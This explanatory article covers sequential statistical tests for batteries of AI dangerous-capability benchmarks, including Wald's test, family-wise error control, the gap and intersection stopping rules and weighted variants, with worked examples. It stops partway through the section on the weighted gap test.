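# Stopping a battery of dangerous-capability benchmarks early: weighted sequential tests, family-wise error and the independence assumption

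## Background: capability batteries, two kinds of error and tests that stop themselves

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Developers and government institutes test new models for many such capabilities, and every run takes time and money. Sequential tests, a statistical method from the 1940s, can reduce both. The evaluator checks the results as they arrive and stops once they support a verdict, instead of fixing the number of questions in advance. The theory is simple for a single benchmark. With many benchmarks, each additional one raises the chance of at least one wrong verdict, and the usual guarantees hold only if the outcomes are independent, which is doubtful for benchmark questions.

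### What the verdicts decide

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, distinguished dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which measure how inclined it is to use those abilities for harm. They wanted the results to inform decisions about training, release and security. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the capabilities that now need assessment: cyberattack, psychological manipulation, deception, AI research, acting without human control, and knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

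Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy that defines capability thresholds for triggering stronger security and deployment controls, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws that build on these policies.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI's policy is to halt further development of a model that reaches Critical until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

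OpenAI applied this policy to a model called Astra in August 2026, when it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By September 1, after more tests, the company had decided that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company responded by delaying parts of the model's development and release, adding new protections against misuse, and restricting access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. Benchmark scores were only part of the evidence. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

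### Questions, trials, benchmarks and batteries

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that test one ability. A trial is one attempt by the model at one question, usually scored pass or fail. If a benchmark has 200 questions and the model attempts each of them five times, the evaluator has 1,000 trials but only 200 questions. A battery is a set of benchmarks run on one model, with a separate verdict for each benchmark.

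Terminology varies. Government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union published a guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in July 2026. The guide uses "test item" for a question, "evaluation" for a benchmark and "testing run" for a battery. It recommends balancing the number of items and trials against the budget, if possible with a power analysis, which calculates before testing how many items are needed to detect a given difference. It leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. A sequential test is one way to make an evaluation cheaper while keeping a stated limit on the chance of error.

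### Two hypotheses and two errors

For each benchmark, the evaluator picks a floor rate, p0, and a higher concern rate, p1, before seeing any results. The capability counts as absent if the true success rate is at or below p0 and as present if it is at or above p1. If the true rate lies between them, neither verdict counts as a mistake. The null hypothesis is that the capability is absent, so rejecting it means declaring the capability present. A signal is a benchmark on which the dangerous capability is really present.

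A false alarm (type I error) is declaring a capability present when it is absent. A missed capability (type II error) is declaring it absent when it is present. The evaluator sets a limit on the chance of each, conventionally written α for false alarms and β for missed capabilities. A false alarm can delay a harmless model and add restrictions that hinder legitimate users. A missed capability can lead a company to release a dangerous model with safeguards fit for a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar dilemma for governments, which may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

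Under this null hypothesis, the evaluator has to show that a capability is present, but companies sometimes require evidence that it is absent. OpenAI acted on Astra in August because it could not show that the capability was absent. The difference matters a great deal in an ordinary test, where failing to reject the null hypothesis may only mean that the sample was small. It matters less in the sequential test described below, which requires positive evidence for "absent" as well as for "present". If the evaluator runs out of money before reaching either verdict, the benchmark is undecided, and a cautious company can treat the capability as not ruled out.

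Choosing p0 and p1 requires a judgement about danger that can't be derived from statistics. OpenAI defines its thresholds by what a model can do rather than by benchmark percentages. The example in the rest of this section uses a floor rate of 0.2 and a concern rate of 0.4. A floor of 0.2 makes sense for multiple-choice questions with five options, because random guessing has a 20% chance of being right. It would be far too high for a cyberattack that an intruder can retry, because five independent attempts with a 20% chance each give a 67% chance of at least one success.

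α and β limit only the errors that come from chance variation in a finite number of trials. If the evaluator used poor prompts or gave the model too few tools, the measured success rate will be too low, and running more trials will not correct it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that testing cannot yet prove that a model lacks a particular dangerous ability, and that the worst behaviour found in testing is only a lower bound on the worst possible. So "absent" has to mean that the capability did not appear under the conditions of the test.

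### Why ten tests at 5% do not make a 5% battery

Suppose a model has none of ten dangerous capabilities, and the evaluator tests for each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of no false alarms is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one is about 40%. With five tests that chance is 23%, and with twenty it is 64%.

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one wrong verdict of a given type in the whole battery. False alarms and missed capabilities have separate rates. If three of the ten capabilities are present, seven tests could give a false alarm and three could miss a capability. With a 5% chance of error on each test, the probability of at least one false alarm is 30%, and the probability of at least one miss is 14%. The evaluator does not know in advance which capabilities are present, so a useful guarantee has to hold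 for every possible combination. Statisticians call this control in the strong sense. *Hidden multiplicity in exploratory multiway ANOVA* explains the term for readers outside the field.

Medicine has a close parallel in the basket trial, in which researchers give one drug to patients with several different cancers and test, for each cancer, whether enough of them respond. *Bayesian and frequentist approaches to sequential monitoring for futility* distinguishes the error rate for a single basket from the family-wise rate over all the baskets in which the drug does not work. For an AI evaluator, limiting the error rate on each benchmark may be enough if each capability leads to its own safeguard, but the evaluator should control the family-wise rate if a positive result on any one benchmark delays the whole release.

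The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. Ten tests at 0.5% each cannot have a combined false-alarm rate above 5%, however strongly their results depend on one another, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The correction can be stricter than necessary. If all ten tests always gave the same result, running each at 5% would produce a family-wise rate of only 5%, and no correction would be needed. *A Rejection Principle for Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses* (2013) gives sequential versions of such corrections that control the family-wise rates of both false alarms and misses.

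### What repeated looks do to an ordinary p-value

The chance of a false alarm also grows within one benchmark if the evaluator keeps checking an ordinary p-value. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as high as the one observed, assuming that the capability is absent. Rejecting the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 5% keeps the chance of a false alarm below 5% only if the evaluator checks once, after a number of trials fixed in advance.

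If a model's true success rate is exactly 0.2, it has a 3.2% chance of passing at least eight of its first 20 trials, which is enough to bring the p-value below 5%. After 40 trials, that takes at least 13 passes, and the chance is 4.3%. An evaluator who looks at both points and stops at the first p-value below 5% raises a false alarm 6.1% of the time, because a lucky streak can trigger an alarm at trial 20 even if it would have faded by trial 40. More looks raise the false-alarm rate further. For a two-sided 5% test on normally distributed data, the textbook figures are about 14% with five equally spaced looks and 19% with ten. An evaluator who never stops looking is certain to see a p-value below 5% eventually.

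One solution is to plan the looks in advance and require stronger evidence at each. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) does this for comparisons between AI agents trained by trial and error. In the paper's example, the experimenter runs each agent five times and checks whether the scores differ clearly. If they do not, the experimenter runs each agent another five times, up to a fixed maximum. The thresholds limit the family-wise error rate across all looks and agents. Researchers in the field had reason to want such a method, because 11 of 18 papers that used a popular set of simulated-robot tasks at a leading machine-learning conference in 2022 had based their conclusions on three to five runs.

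### Wald's test, step by step

The statistician Abraham Wald found a quantity that the evaluator can check after every trial. In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), he called the method the sequential probability ratio test. His companion article for practical users, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), starts from the choices already described, which are two values of a percentage and the risk of a wrong decision that the investigator can tolerate at each value.

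The quantity is the log-likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio compares the probability of the observed passes and fails at a success rate of p1 with their probability at p0, and its natural logarithm is a running total of evidence for "present" over "absent". For pass/fail trials the procedure is short:

1. Start the total at zero.
2. After a pass, add log(p1/p0). After a fail, add log((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)), which is a negative number.
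3. If the total reaches the upper limit, log((1 − β)/α), stop and declare the capability present. If it reaches the lower limit, log(β/(1 − α)), stop and declare it absent. Otherwise run another trial.

With p0 = 0.2 and p1 = 0.4, a pass adds log 2, or 0.693, and a fail subtracts 0.288. A pass weighs more because it is the rarer event at both rates. With both errors at 5% the limits are plus and minus log 19, or 2.94. A model that happens to do well might produce this sequence:

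| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | fail | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Total | −0.29 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 1.22 | 1.91 | 2.60 | 2.32 | 3.01 |

At the tenth trial the total exceeds 2.94 and the evaluator declares the capability present. The evaluator can also apply the rule without logarithms, by counting passes. After n trials, the evaluator stops and declares the capability present if the number of passes is at least 0.293n + 3.0, or absent if it is at most 0.293n − 3.0. After 30 trials, for instance, testing continues if there have been 6 to 11 passes.

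Checking after every trial does no harm here. Every sequence of outcomes that ends at the upper limit is at least 19 times as probable when the success rate is p1 as when it is p0. The probabilities of all such sequences add up to at most 1 at p1, so they add up to at most 1/19, or 5.3%, at p0. That second sum is the chance of ever raising a false alarm, even with a check after every trial. The true figure is usually lower, because the last step tends to carry the total a little past the limit. An evaluator who wants a strict 5% guarantee can move the limits out to log 20, which is 3.00. The same argument in reverse limits the chance of missing a capability. Both errors are less likely when the success rate is below p0 or above p1.

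#### How long the test takes

The length of the test depends on the average evidence per trial. If the capability is present, with a pass rate of p1 = 40%, the total rises by an average of 0.4 × 0.693 − 0.6 × 0.288 = 0.105 per trial. If it is absent, with a pass rate of p0, the total falls by an average of 0.092. The sizes of these average changes are the information per trial, or the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two hypotheses. The test ends near the correct limit 95% of the time and near the wrong one 5% of the time, so the total moves an average of about 0.9 × 2.94 = 2.65 in the right direction. Dividing this by the information per trial gives an expected length of about 25 trials if the capability is present and 29 if it is absent. The total slightly overshoots the limit at the end, which adds a few more trials.

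A fixed-size test with the same two error limits needs about 54 trials, so the sequential test saves roughly half. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that, among all tests with the same error probabilities, Wald's needs the fewest trials on average when the true success rate is either of the two hypothesized values.

That result doesn't cover true success rates between p0 and p1. At a rate of 0.293 the total has no tendency to rise or fall, and the same kind of approximation gives an average of about 43 trials. Single runs can also go well past 54 trials, so a laboratory with a fixed budget needs a cap, and a capped test may end without a verdict. The gap between p0 and p1 affects the number of trials more than any of this. With a concern rate of 0.3 instead of 0.4, each trial gives about a quarter as much information, and the expected length rises to between 94 and 103 trials.

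With a Bonferroni correction, a ten-benchmark battery must hold each kind of error to 0.5% on each benchmark, which moves the stopping limits to plus and minus 5.29. Each test then takes 50 to 57 trials on average, compared with about 131 for the fixed-size test. Making errors ten times rarer doubles the average number of trials, because the stopping limits grow only logarithmically as the permitted error shrinks.

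Clear-cut results end the test much sooner. Five passes in a row are enough to conclude "present", and eleven fails in a row are enough for "absent". In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described attacks by OpenAI models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). At the illustrative rates used here, Wald's test would have ended after GPT-6.2 Astra's fifth success. That would have been enough to judge which side of a line the model falls on, but the other seven attempts give a better estimate of how often it succeeds.

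### What i.i.d. means and where the test relies on it

Outcomes are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., when each has the same chances and knowing one does not change the chances of the others. Wald's likelihood ratio does not require this in general, but the simple arithmetic above does. The evaluator can add one step per trial because the probabilities of independent outcomes multiply, and logarithms turn products into sums. A pass adds 0.693 on every question because every trial has the same chance of success. The expected lengths of 25 and 29 trials come from dividing by a single figure for the information per trial, which also assumes that all trials are alike.

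Differences in difficulty between questions do not by themselves break the assumption. If the evaluator draws each question at random from a large pool and asks it once, the chance of a pass on every draw is the average for the pool, and the result of one draw does not help predict the next. The success rate then describes the model's performance on the whole pool. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the US standards institute NIST distinguishes this from accuracy on one fixed set of questions, which has a different margin of error.

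Repeated attempts at the same question can raise the false-alarm rate. Suppose a model can solve 20% of the questions in a pool and always gives the same answer to the same question. The evaluator asks each question five times before moving on. If the model can solve the first question, it passes five times in a row and the test ends with a verdict of "present". The chance of this on the first question alone is 20%, four times the false-alarm rate that the evaluator meant to allow.

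Independence between benchmarks also matters in a battery. The 40% figure for ten tests depends on it, though the Bonferroni bound does not. Liu and Song (2026) set out the standard model in *Sequential Multiple Testing*. It has several streams of data, each with its own null and alternative hypothesis. The data are i.i.d. within each stream, and the streams are independent of each other. Some researchers let each stream stop as soon as its own evidence is sufficient, as in separate Wald tests. Others, including Liu and Song, stop all the streams at the same time.

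## Ending all the tests together: the gap and intersection rules of Song and Fellouris

Stopping each benchmark separately frees the rest of its budget, while a joint stopping rule keeps every benchmark running until the evidence on the whole battery is strong enough.

Bartroff and Lai took the separate approach in 2010, in the first sequential test to control the family-wise rate of false alarms. It works with any standard sequential test on each benchmark, however strongly the benchmarks depend on one another, but it sets no limit on missed capabilities. Bartroff and Song (2013), in *Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling Type I and II Familywise Error*, added that limit. Their procedure adapts a method for fixed-size tests that Holm published in 1979:

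1. Run all the open benchmarks until the log-likelihood ratio of at least one of them reaches the strictest upper or lower limit.
2. Give that benchmark its verdict and stop running it.
3. Relax the limit on the side of that verdict for the benchmarks that remain, and continue.

With ten benchmarks, a 5% limit on false alarms and a 20% limit on misses, the first verdict of "present" requires a log-likelihood ratio of 5.28. If the evaluator has declared nine capabilities present, the tenth requires only 2.98. The threshold can fall because each correct verdict of "present" leaves one fewer benchmark on which a false alarm could happen. Medical researchers also drop questions one at a time. The Women's Health Initiative, a large trial of hormone therapy, dropped its cardiovascular outcomes in 2002 and its cancer outcomes in 2005 but kept following the participants for dementia.

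De and Baron introduced the joint approach in 2012, in the first sequential procedures to control the family-wise rates of both types of error. They had in mind studies where each new patient supplies one measurement for every hypothesis, so recruitment continues until every hypothesis is decided. In *Asymptotically optimal, sequential, multiple testing procedures with prior information* (2016), Song and Fellouris call the savings over fixed-size tests in De and Baron's simulations substantial, and work out the fewest trials any joint test could need and which rules come close to that minimum.

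### Three stopping rules

Suppose the evaluator runs one trial on each of the battery's K benchmarks in every round and keeps a separate log-likelihood ratio for each benchmark, as in Wald's test. The right stopping rule depends on what the evaluator knows beforehand about the number of signals.

The **intersection rule**, which comes from De and Baron, requires no such knowledge:

1. Set the upper limit at log(K/α) and the lower limit at −log(K/β).
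2. After each round, check whether every log-likelihood ratio is at or beyond one of the limits. If any is still between them, run another round.
3. Otherwise stop, and declare present the capabilities with positive log-likelihood ratios.

Testing stops only when all the benchmarks are outside the undecided range at the same moment. A benchmark that crosses a limit early and then drifts back keeps the whole battery running. For ten benchmarks and 5% errors, the limits are plus and minus 5.30, almost the same as with the Bonferroni correction.

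The **gap rule** is for an evaluator who knows that exactly m capabilities are present but not which ones:

1. Rank the benchmarks by log-likelihood ratio after each round.
2. Stop when the m-th highest exceeds the next one by at least log(m(K − m)/α), using β instead of α if β is smaller.
3. Declare the top m capabilities present and the rest absent.

Here is a battery of four benchmarks, two of them signals, with the floor rate of 0.2 and concern rate of 0.4 used earlier:

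| Benchmark | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes in 20 trials | 10 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Log-likelihood ratio | 4.05 | 2.09 | −2.81 | −3.79 |

With 5% error rates, the limits of the intersection rule are plus and minus 4.38, and the gap rule requires a gap of 4.38. None of the four benchmarks has reached a limit, so testing continues under the intersection rule. But B is ahead of C by 4.90, so testing stops under the gap rule, and the evaluator declares A and B present. When all the benchmarks have the same floor and concern rates, the gap depends only on the difference in passes. In this battery, the evaluator can stop under the gap rule as soon as the second-best benchmark has five more passes than the third.

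Evaluators will rarely know exactly how many dangerous capabilities a new model has, and a wrong number leads to wrong verdicts. With m set at 2, the gap rule always ends with two verdicts of "present", even for a harmless model. It is more realistic for evaluators to set a lower and an upper bound on the number. For example, if an older model had two of the capabilities, its successor probably has at least two.

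Song and Fellouris designed the **gap-intersection rule** for an evaluator who knows that there are at least ℓ and at most u signals. The evaluator stops as soon as one of these conditions holds:

- Every log-likelihood ratio is outside the intersection limits, and between ℓ and u of them are positive. The positive ones count as present.
- All but the top ℓ benchmarks are at or below the lower limit, and the ℓ-th is ahead of the next by at least log(K(K − ℓ)/α). The top ℓ count as present.
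- The top u benchmarks are at or above the upper limit, and the u-th is ahead of the next by at least log(uK/β). The top u count as present.

The second condition saves time when the number of signals is at its minimum. Once signals are clearly absent from the other benchmarks, the top ℓ must all have one, so they need a clear lead over the rest but don't have to reach the upper limit. The third condition saves time in the same way when the number of signals is at its maximum. With no useful bounds (ℓ = 0 and u = K), only the first condition can apply, and the rule becomes the intersection rule.

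### Why the error limits hold

The intersection rule combines the argument for Wald's test with the Bonferroni bound. If a capability is absent, the chance that its log-likelihood ratio ever reaches log(K/α) is at most α/K, so the chance of at least one false alarm among K benchmarks is at most α. The lower limit bounds the chance of at least one miss in the same way.

If the gap rule gives a wrong answer, some absent capability outranks some present one by at least the required gap. The record of passes and fails is then at least m(K − m)/α times as probable with those two capabilities swapped as it is in the true situation, so the probability of this error for any given pair is at most α/(m(K − m)). There are m(K − m) pairs of one present and one absent capability, so the total probability of a wrong answer is at most α. The swap comparison relies on independent benchmarks, because only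 then is the difference between the two capabilities' log-likelihood ratios the log-likelihood ratio for the swap. The intersection rule does not need independence for its error control.

These bounds are safe but loose. Song and Fellouris simulated ten benchmarks with normally distributed scores and a required gap of 10. The gap rule made a mistake in about 5 to 6 of every 100,000 batteries, 8 to 18 times less often than the bound allows. They suggest finding sharper limits by simulation before testing begins. Ordinary simulation would need a huge number of runs to observe errors this rare, so they simulate situations in which errors are common and reweight the results by the likelihood ratio. Sharper limits shorten the test only modestly, because its length depends on the logarithm of the permitted error. In the battery with five signals, a bound 18 times too high accounts for roughly 12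 of the 81 trials per benchmark.

### The fewest trials any joint test can need

Song and Fellouris derived a lower limit on the expected stopping time of every joint test that meets the error limits. The limit comes from comparing the true set of signals with each rival set that the evaluator cannot rule out in advance. Telling the two sets apart with errors of 5% requires an average of at least 2.65 units of log-likelihood evidence, the same as for a single Wald test. Each round adds, on average, the information per trial from only the benchmarks on which the two sets differ. Dividing the evidence required by the evidence per round gives a minimum number of rounds, which is highest for the rival that is hardest to exclude.

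If the evaluator knows nothing about the number of signals, the hardest alternative to rule out differs from the truth on only one benchmark, the least informative one. That benchmark therefore determines how long the whole battery runs. The others may have produced overwhelming evidence long before, but that evidence doesn't help rule out this alternative.

If the evaluator knows exactly how many of the tested capabilities the model has, they can rule out every set of a different size. Any remaining wrong set replaces at least one present capability with an absent one, so it differs from the truth on at least two benchmarks, and both provide evidence against it. When the two are equally informative, the evidence accumulates twice as fast as it would from one benchmark, and the test needs half as many trials.

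The table gives the leading term of the minimum as the permitted errors shrink. I₁ is the smallest information per trial among the present capabilities, and I₀ is the smallest among the absent ones. The last column uses permitted errors of 5%, a floor rate of 0.2 and a concern rate of 0.4, which give an I₁ of 0.105 and an I₀ of 0.092.

| What the evaluator knows | Leading term of the minimum | Trials per benchmark |
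|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the number | the larger of log(1/α)/I₁ and log(1/β)/I₀ | 33 |
| Bounds, with the true number strictly between them | the same | 33 |
| Bounds, with the true number at the lower one | the larger of log(1/β)/I₀ and log(1/α)/(I₀ + I₁) | 33 |
| Bounds, with the true number at the upper one | the larger of log(1/α)/I₁ and log(1/β)/(I₀ + I₁) | 29 |
| The exact number | log(1/α)/(I₀ + I₁), with the smaller of α and β | 15 |

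Song and Fellouris proved that their rules are asymptotically optimal for i.i.d. trials, meaning that the ratio of each rule's expected stopping time to the corresponding minimum tends to one as the permitted errors tend to zero. This holds for the intersection rule when the evaluator knows nothing, the gap rule when the evaluator knows the exact number, and the gap-intersection rule when the evaluator has bounds on it.

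Knowing bounds on the number of signals helps little. If the errors are equal and all the benchmarks are equally informative in both directions, bounds do not change the leading term of the expected number of trials, while knowing the exact number halves it. In simulations with five signals among ten benchmarks, the gap rule, which uses the exact number, took an average of 81 trials per benchmark. This was about half the 153 that the gap-intersection rule took with bounds of three and seven, at a similar error rate.

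### What "asymptotically optimal" leaves out

A rule is asymptotically optimal if the ratio of its trials to the minimum tends to one, but the difference between them can keep growing. If the minimum is n trials and a rule takes n plus the square root of n, the rule is asymptotically optimal, yet it takes 10 extra trials when n is 100 and 1,000 extra when n is a million. The leading term also doesn't depend on the number of benchmarks, so the table gives 33 trials for either two benchmarks or two hundred, even though each extra benchmark widens the limits of the intersection rule and adds another test to wait for.

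These omissions are large in practice. At the error rates in Song and Fellouris's simulations, a few in 100,000, the leading terms are about 39 trials for the gap rule and 82 for the gap-intersection rule. The simulated averages with five signals were 81 and 153, about twice as many. Song and Fellouris call the convergence relatively slow. Part of the discrepancy arises because the leading term is lower than any real test can achieve.

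Liu and Song (2026) call a rule second-order optimal if the difference between its expected stopping time and the true minimum stays bounded as the permitted errors tend to zero. They proved that the intersection rule meets this stronger standard for family-wise errors, provided that α and β shrink at the same rate. The earlier theory let them shrink at any rates.

The proof uses a Bayesian rule that Lorden studied in 1967. The rule treats every possible set of signals as equally likely at the start, assigns a loss to each round of trials and to wrong verdicts, and stops when the expected loss from wrong verdicts falls below the loss from another round. Lorden showed that the rule's total loss exceeds the minimum by no more than the loss from a fixed number of rounds. Liu and Song showed that the intersection rule never stops later than a suitable version of Lorden's rule, and from this they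 derived a limit on how far the intersection rule can exceed the minimum.

The proof shows that the excess stops growing, but the limit it gives can be very large. For ten benchmarks and a limit on the chance of any wrong verdict, the constants in the proof allow an excess of more than 20 million trials per benchmark. An evaluator can find the actual excess only by simulation.

Their second result is more useful for planning. When several benchmarks tie for least informative, the minimum has a second term, which grows with the square root of log(1/α). This term arises because the battery can't stop until the benchmark furthest behind has enough evidence, and after n trials the log-likelihood ratios of equally informative benchmarks are scattered around their average by an amount proportional to the square root of n.

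The formula gives these values for ten benchmarks with all the capabilities absent, at the usual floor and concern rates:

| Permitted error | Leading term | Second term |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33 | 38 |
| 1 in 100 million | 201 | 94 |
| 1 in 10^100 | 2,516 | 331 |

At a 5% error rate, the term that first-order theory omits is larger than the one it keeps. Even at 1 in 10^100, far smaller than any practical error rate, the omitted term adds 13%. The formula is meant for very small error rates, so its values at 5% indicate the size of the problem and are not a forecast. They also leave out the wider limits that a ten-benchmark battery needs. Adding log 10 to each limit requires another 25 trials.

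The second term vanishes if one benchmark is strictly less informative than all the others, because the others will usually have finished by the time it does. The leading term is then correct to within a constant.

Liu and Song checked the approximation on simulated batteries of 20 and 50 benchmarks with normally distributed scores and no signals. As the permitted error fell, the average stopping time moved further from the leading term alone, but its distance from the two-term formula stayed roughly level. They proved only that this distance grows very slowly at most, and they leave open whether it is bounded. The two-term formula was more accurate for 20 benchmarks than for 50.

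### What a joint stop costs

These results are stated in rounds, but a developer pays for trials. Under a joint stop, every benchmark runs for as many trials as the slowest, so the total number of trials is the number of benchmarks times the common stopping time. With separate stops, it is the sum of the individual stopping times.

Bartroff and Song compared the two designs by simulating 100,000 batteries of ten independent pass/fail benchmarks, with a floor rate of 0.4, a concern rate of 0.6 and two signals. The family-wise limits were 5% for false alarms and 20% for misses.

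| Method | Trials in the whole battery | At least one false alarm | At least one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential Holm, separate stops | 480 | 3.4% | 7.0% |
| Wald tests with a Bonferroni correction, separate stops | 533 | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| Intersection rule, joint stop | 1,145 | 1.1% | 2.6% |
| Fixed-size Holm test | 1,200 | 2.9% | 7.5% |

The joint stop used more than twice as many trials as the separate Wald tests and saved less than 5% compared with the fixed-size test. With 20 benchmarks and ten signals, it used 3,406 trials, more than the fixed-size test's 3,040. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the intersection rule, because the extra trials made its verdicts more accurate than the error limits required. An evaluator could avoid some of those extra trials by using simulation to tighten the stopping limits.

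Song and Fellouris made that adjustment when they compared the intersection rule with separate Wald tests, measuring the time until the last verdict. The intersection rule finished sooner at every error rate they tried. In a separate test, a benchmark that crosses the wrong limit early gets the wrong verdict immediately. Under the intersection rule it keeps running and can still reach the right one, so narrower limits are enough for the same error rate. The rule is therefore a good way to get the complete set of verdicts sooner when all the benchmarks run in parallel, but a poor way to save trials.

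A joint stop wastes the most trials when benchmarks differ in how much evidence each trial provides. Suppose that nine of ten benchmarks have a concern rate of 0.4, the tenth has a concern rate of 0.3, and all ten capabilities are absent. With the limits at plus and minus 5.30, stopping each benchmark separately takes about 58 trials for each of the nine and about 206 for the tenth, or around 730 in total. A joint stop takes at least 2,060, and most of the extra trials are run on benchmarks whose verdicts were already clear.

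Xing and Fellouris (2023), in *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Multiple Testing with Asynchronous Decisions*, proved more generally that, to first order, the best joint test takes as long as the slowest benchmark would need under the best possible test. A joint stop therefore delays every verdict except the slowest. They also considered four benchmarks, two of which supply a quarter as much information per trial as the other two. With between one and three signals, in most of the cases they examined, a joint stop makes the two more informative benchmarks run four times as long as necessary. If a quick benchmark needs one unit of testing and a slow one needs four, stopping each separately takes ten units in total and stopping them together takes sixteen.

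They recommend joint stopping when someone has to act on all the verdicts together, and separate stopping when each verdict leads to its own action. A release decision that depends on the whole battery is of the first kind, but the evaluator can still stop each benchmark separately and hold the verdicts until the last one arrives. In De and Baron's clinical setting, a patient who is still in the study for one measurement can often supply the others with little extra effort. With an AI benchmark, each trial run after the verdict takes as much effort as the trials before it.

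The case for running all the benchmarks to the end is stronger if the evaluator knows the exact number of signals, because each benchmark then supplies evidence about the others. Xing and Fellouris designed a method that uses this evidence but gives each verdict as soon as it is ready, and they compared the older rules with it in a battery of ten equally informative benchmarks. At a family-wise error of 1%, separate Wald tests took at least 22% longer than the new method to reach a verdict on a signal, and the gap rule took at least 28% longer when there was more than one signal. At 1 in 100 million, these minimums were 54% and 14%. Knowing the exact number therefore gave the gap rule no clear advantage over separate Wald tests at 1%, and the predicted halving began to appear only at error rates far below what an evaluator would normally set.

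## Adding weights: the tests of Bose and Bartroff

The gap and intersection rules apply the same limits to every benchmark, but an evaluator may have reasons to treat benchmarks differently. For example, an older model may have come close to one capability and nowhere near another, or one capability may be much more dangerous than the rest. Bose and Bartroff (2025), in *Weighted Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing*, build such information into the rules of Song and Fellouris by giving each benchmark a weight before testing starts.

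### Holm's weights and the unequal split of α

The idea comes from fixed-size tests. Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, gave each hypothesis a positive constant to indicate its importance. His weighted procedure has three steps:

1. Divide each p-value by the weight of its hypothesis and find the smallest result.
2. Compare it with α divided by the total weight of all the hypotheses still open. If it is larger, stop.
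3. Otherwise reject that null hypothesis, remove its weight from the total, and repeat with the rest.

Suppose α is 5% and three benchmarks have weights of 4, 1 and 1. At the start, the heavy benchmark needs a p-value of at most 3.3%, and each light one needs at most 0.83%. If the evaluator declares the heavy capability present, the two light benchmarks then share the full 5%, at 2.5% each. Compared with equal weights, the evaluator is more likely to detect the heavy capability and less likely to detect the light ones. Holm proved that the chance of any false alarm stays within α, whichever capabilities are absent.

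Many evaluators use weights without knowing it. In a Bonferroni correction, the evaluator can divide α unequally, giving benchmark j a share αⱼ and declaring the capability present if the p-value pⱼ is at most αⱼ, as long as the shares add up to α. Bose and Bartroff point out that this is the same as setting Wⱼ = αⱼ/(α/K), where K is the number of benchmarks, and comparing |log pⱼ| + log Wⱼ with a single threshold, |log(α/K)|. An evaluator who allots 3% to one benchmark and 1% to each of two others has given them weights of 1.8, 0.6 and 0.6.

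These weights are attached to the hypotheses and change how much evidence each verdict requires, without changing the definition of an error. Genovese, Roeder and Wasserman (2006), in *False discovery control with p-value weighting*, contrast this with loss weighting, which Benjamini and Hochberg studied in 1997. In loss weighting, the weights are part of the error rate, so a false alarm on an important hypothesis counts for more. Bose and Bartroff follow Holm and control the ordinary family-wise error rate, in which every false alarm counts equally. A weight of 4 on a bioweapons benchmark therefore does not mean that a mistake there is four times as serious.

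### A head start for the evidence

In the sequential version, the evaluator adds the logarithm of the weight to the log-likelihood ratio. For benchmark j after n trials, the weighted log-likelihood ratio is

λ_W(n) = λ(n) + log Wⱼ,

where λ(n) is the ordinary running total. A benchmark with a weight above 1 starts ahead of zero, and one with a weight below 1 starts behind.

With the floor rate of 0.2 and concern rate of 0.4 used so far, a pass adds log 2 to the total. A weight of 2 therefore has the same effect as one extra pass before the first trial. The weight's contribution is fixed while evidence from the trials accumulates, so the weight matters less the longer the test runs.

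The formula can also be read in Bayesian terms, because if Wⱼ is the evaluator's prior odds that the capability is present, the weighted log-likelihood ratio is the logarithm of the odds after seeing the trials. An evaluator who gives one capability a 50% chance of being present and another a 20% chance has prior odds of 1 and 0.25, so the first benchmark gets four times the weight of the second. Bose and Bartroff describe their approach as mainly frequentist. The evaluator can choose weights from prior beliefs, but the limit on the family-wise error holds even if those beliefs are wrong.

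### The weighted gap test and the price of weighting

The weighted gap test, like the gap rule, is for an evaluator who knows that exactly m capabilities are present. The steps are the same, except that the evaluator ranks the benchmarks by weighted log-likelihood ratio and the required gap is log(1/α) + log C_W.

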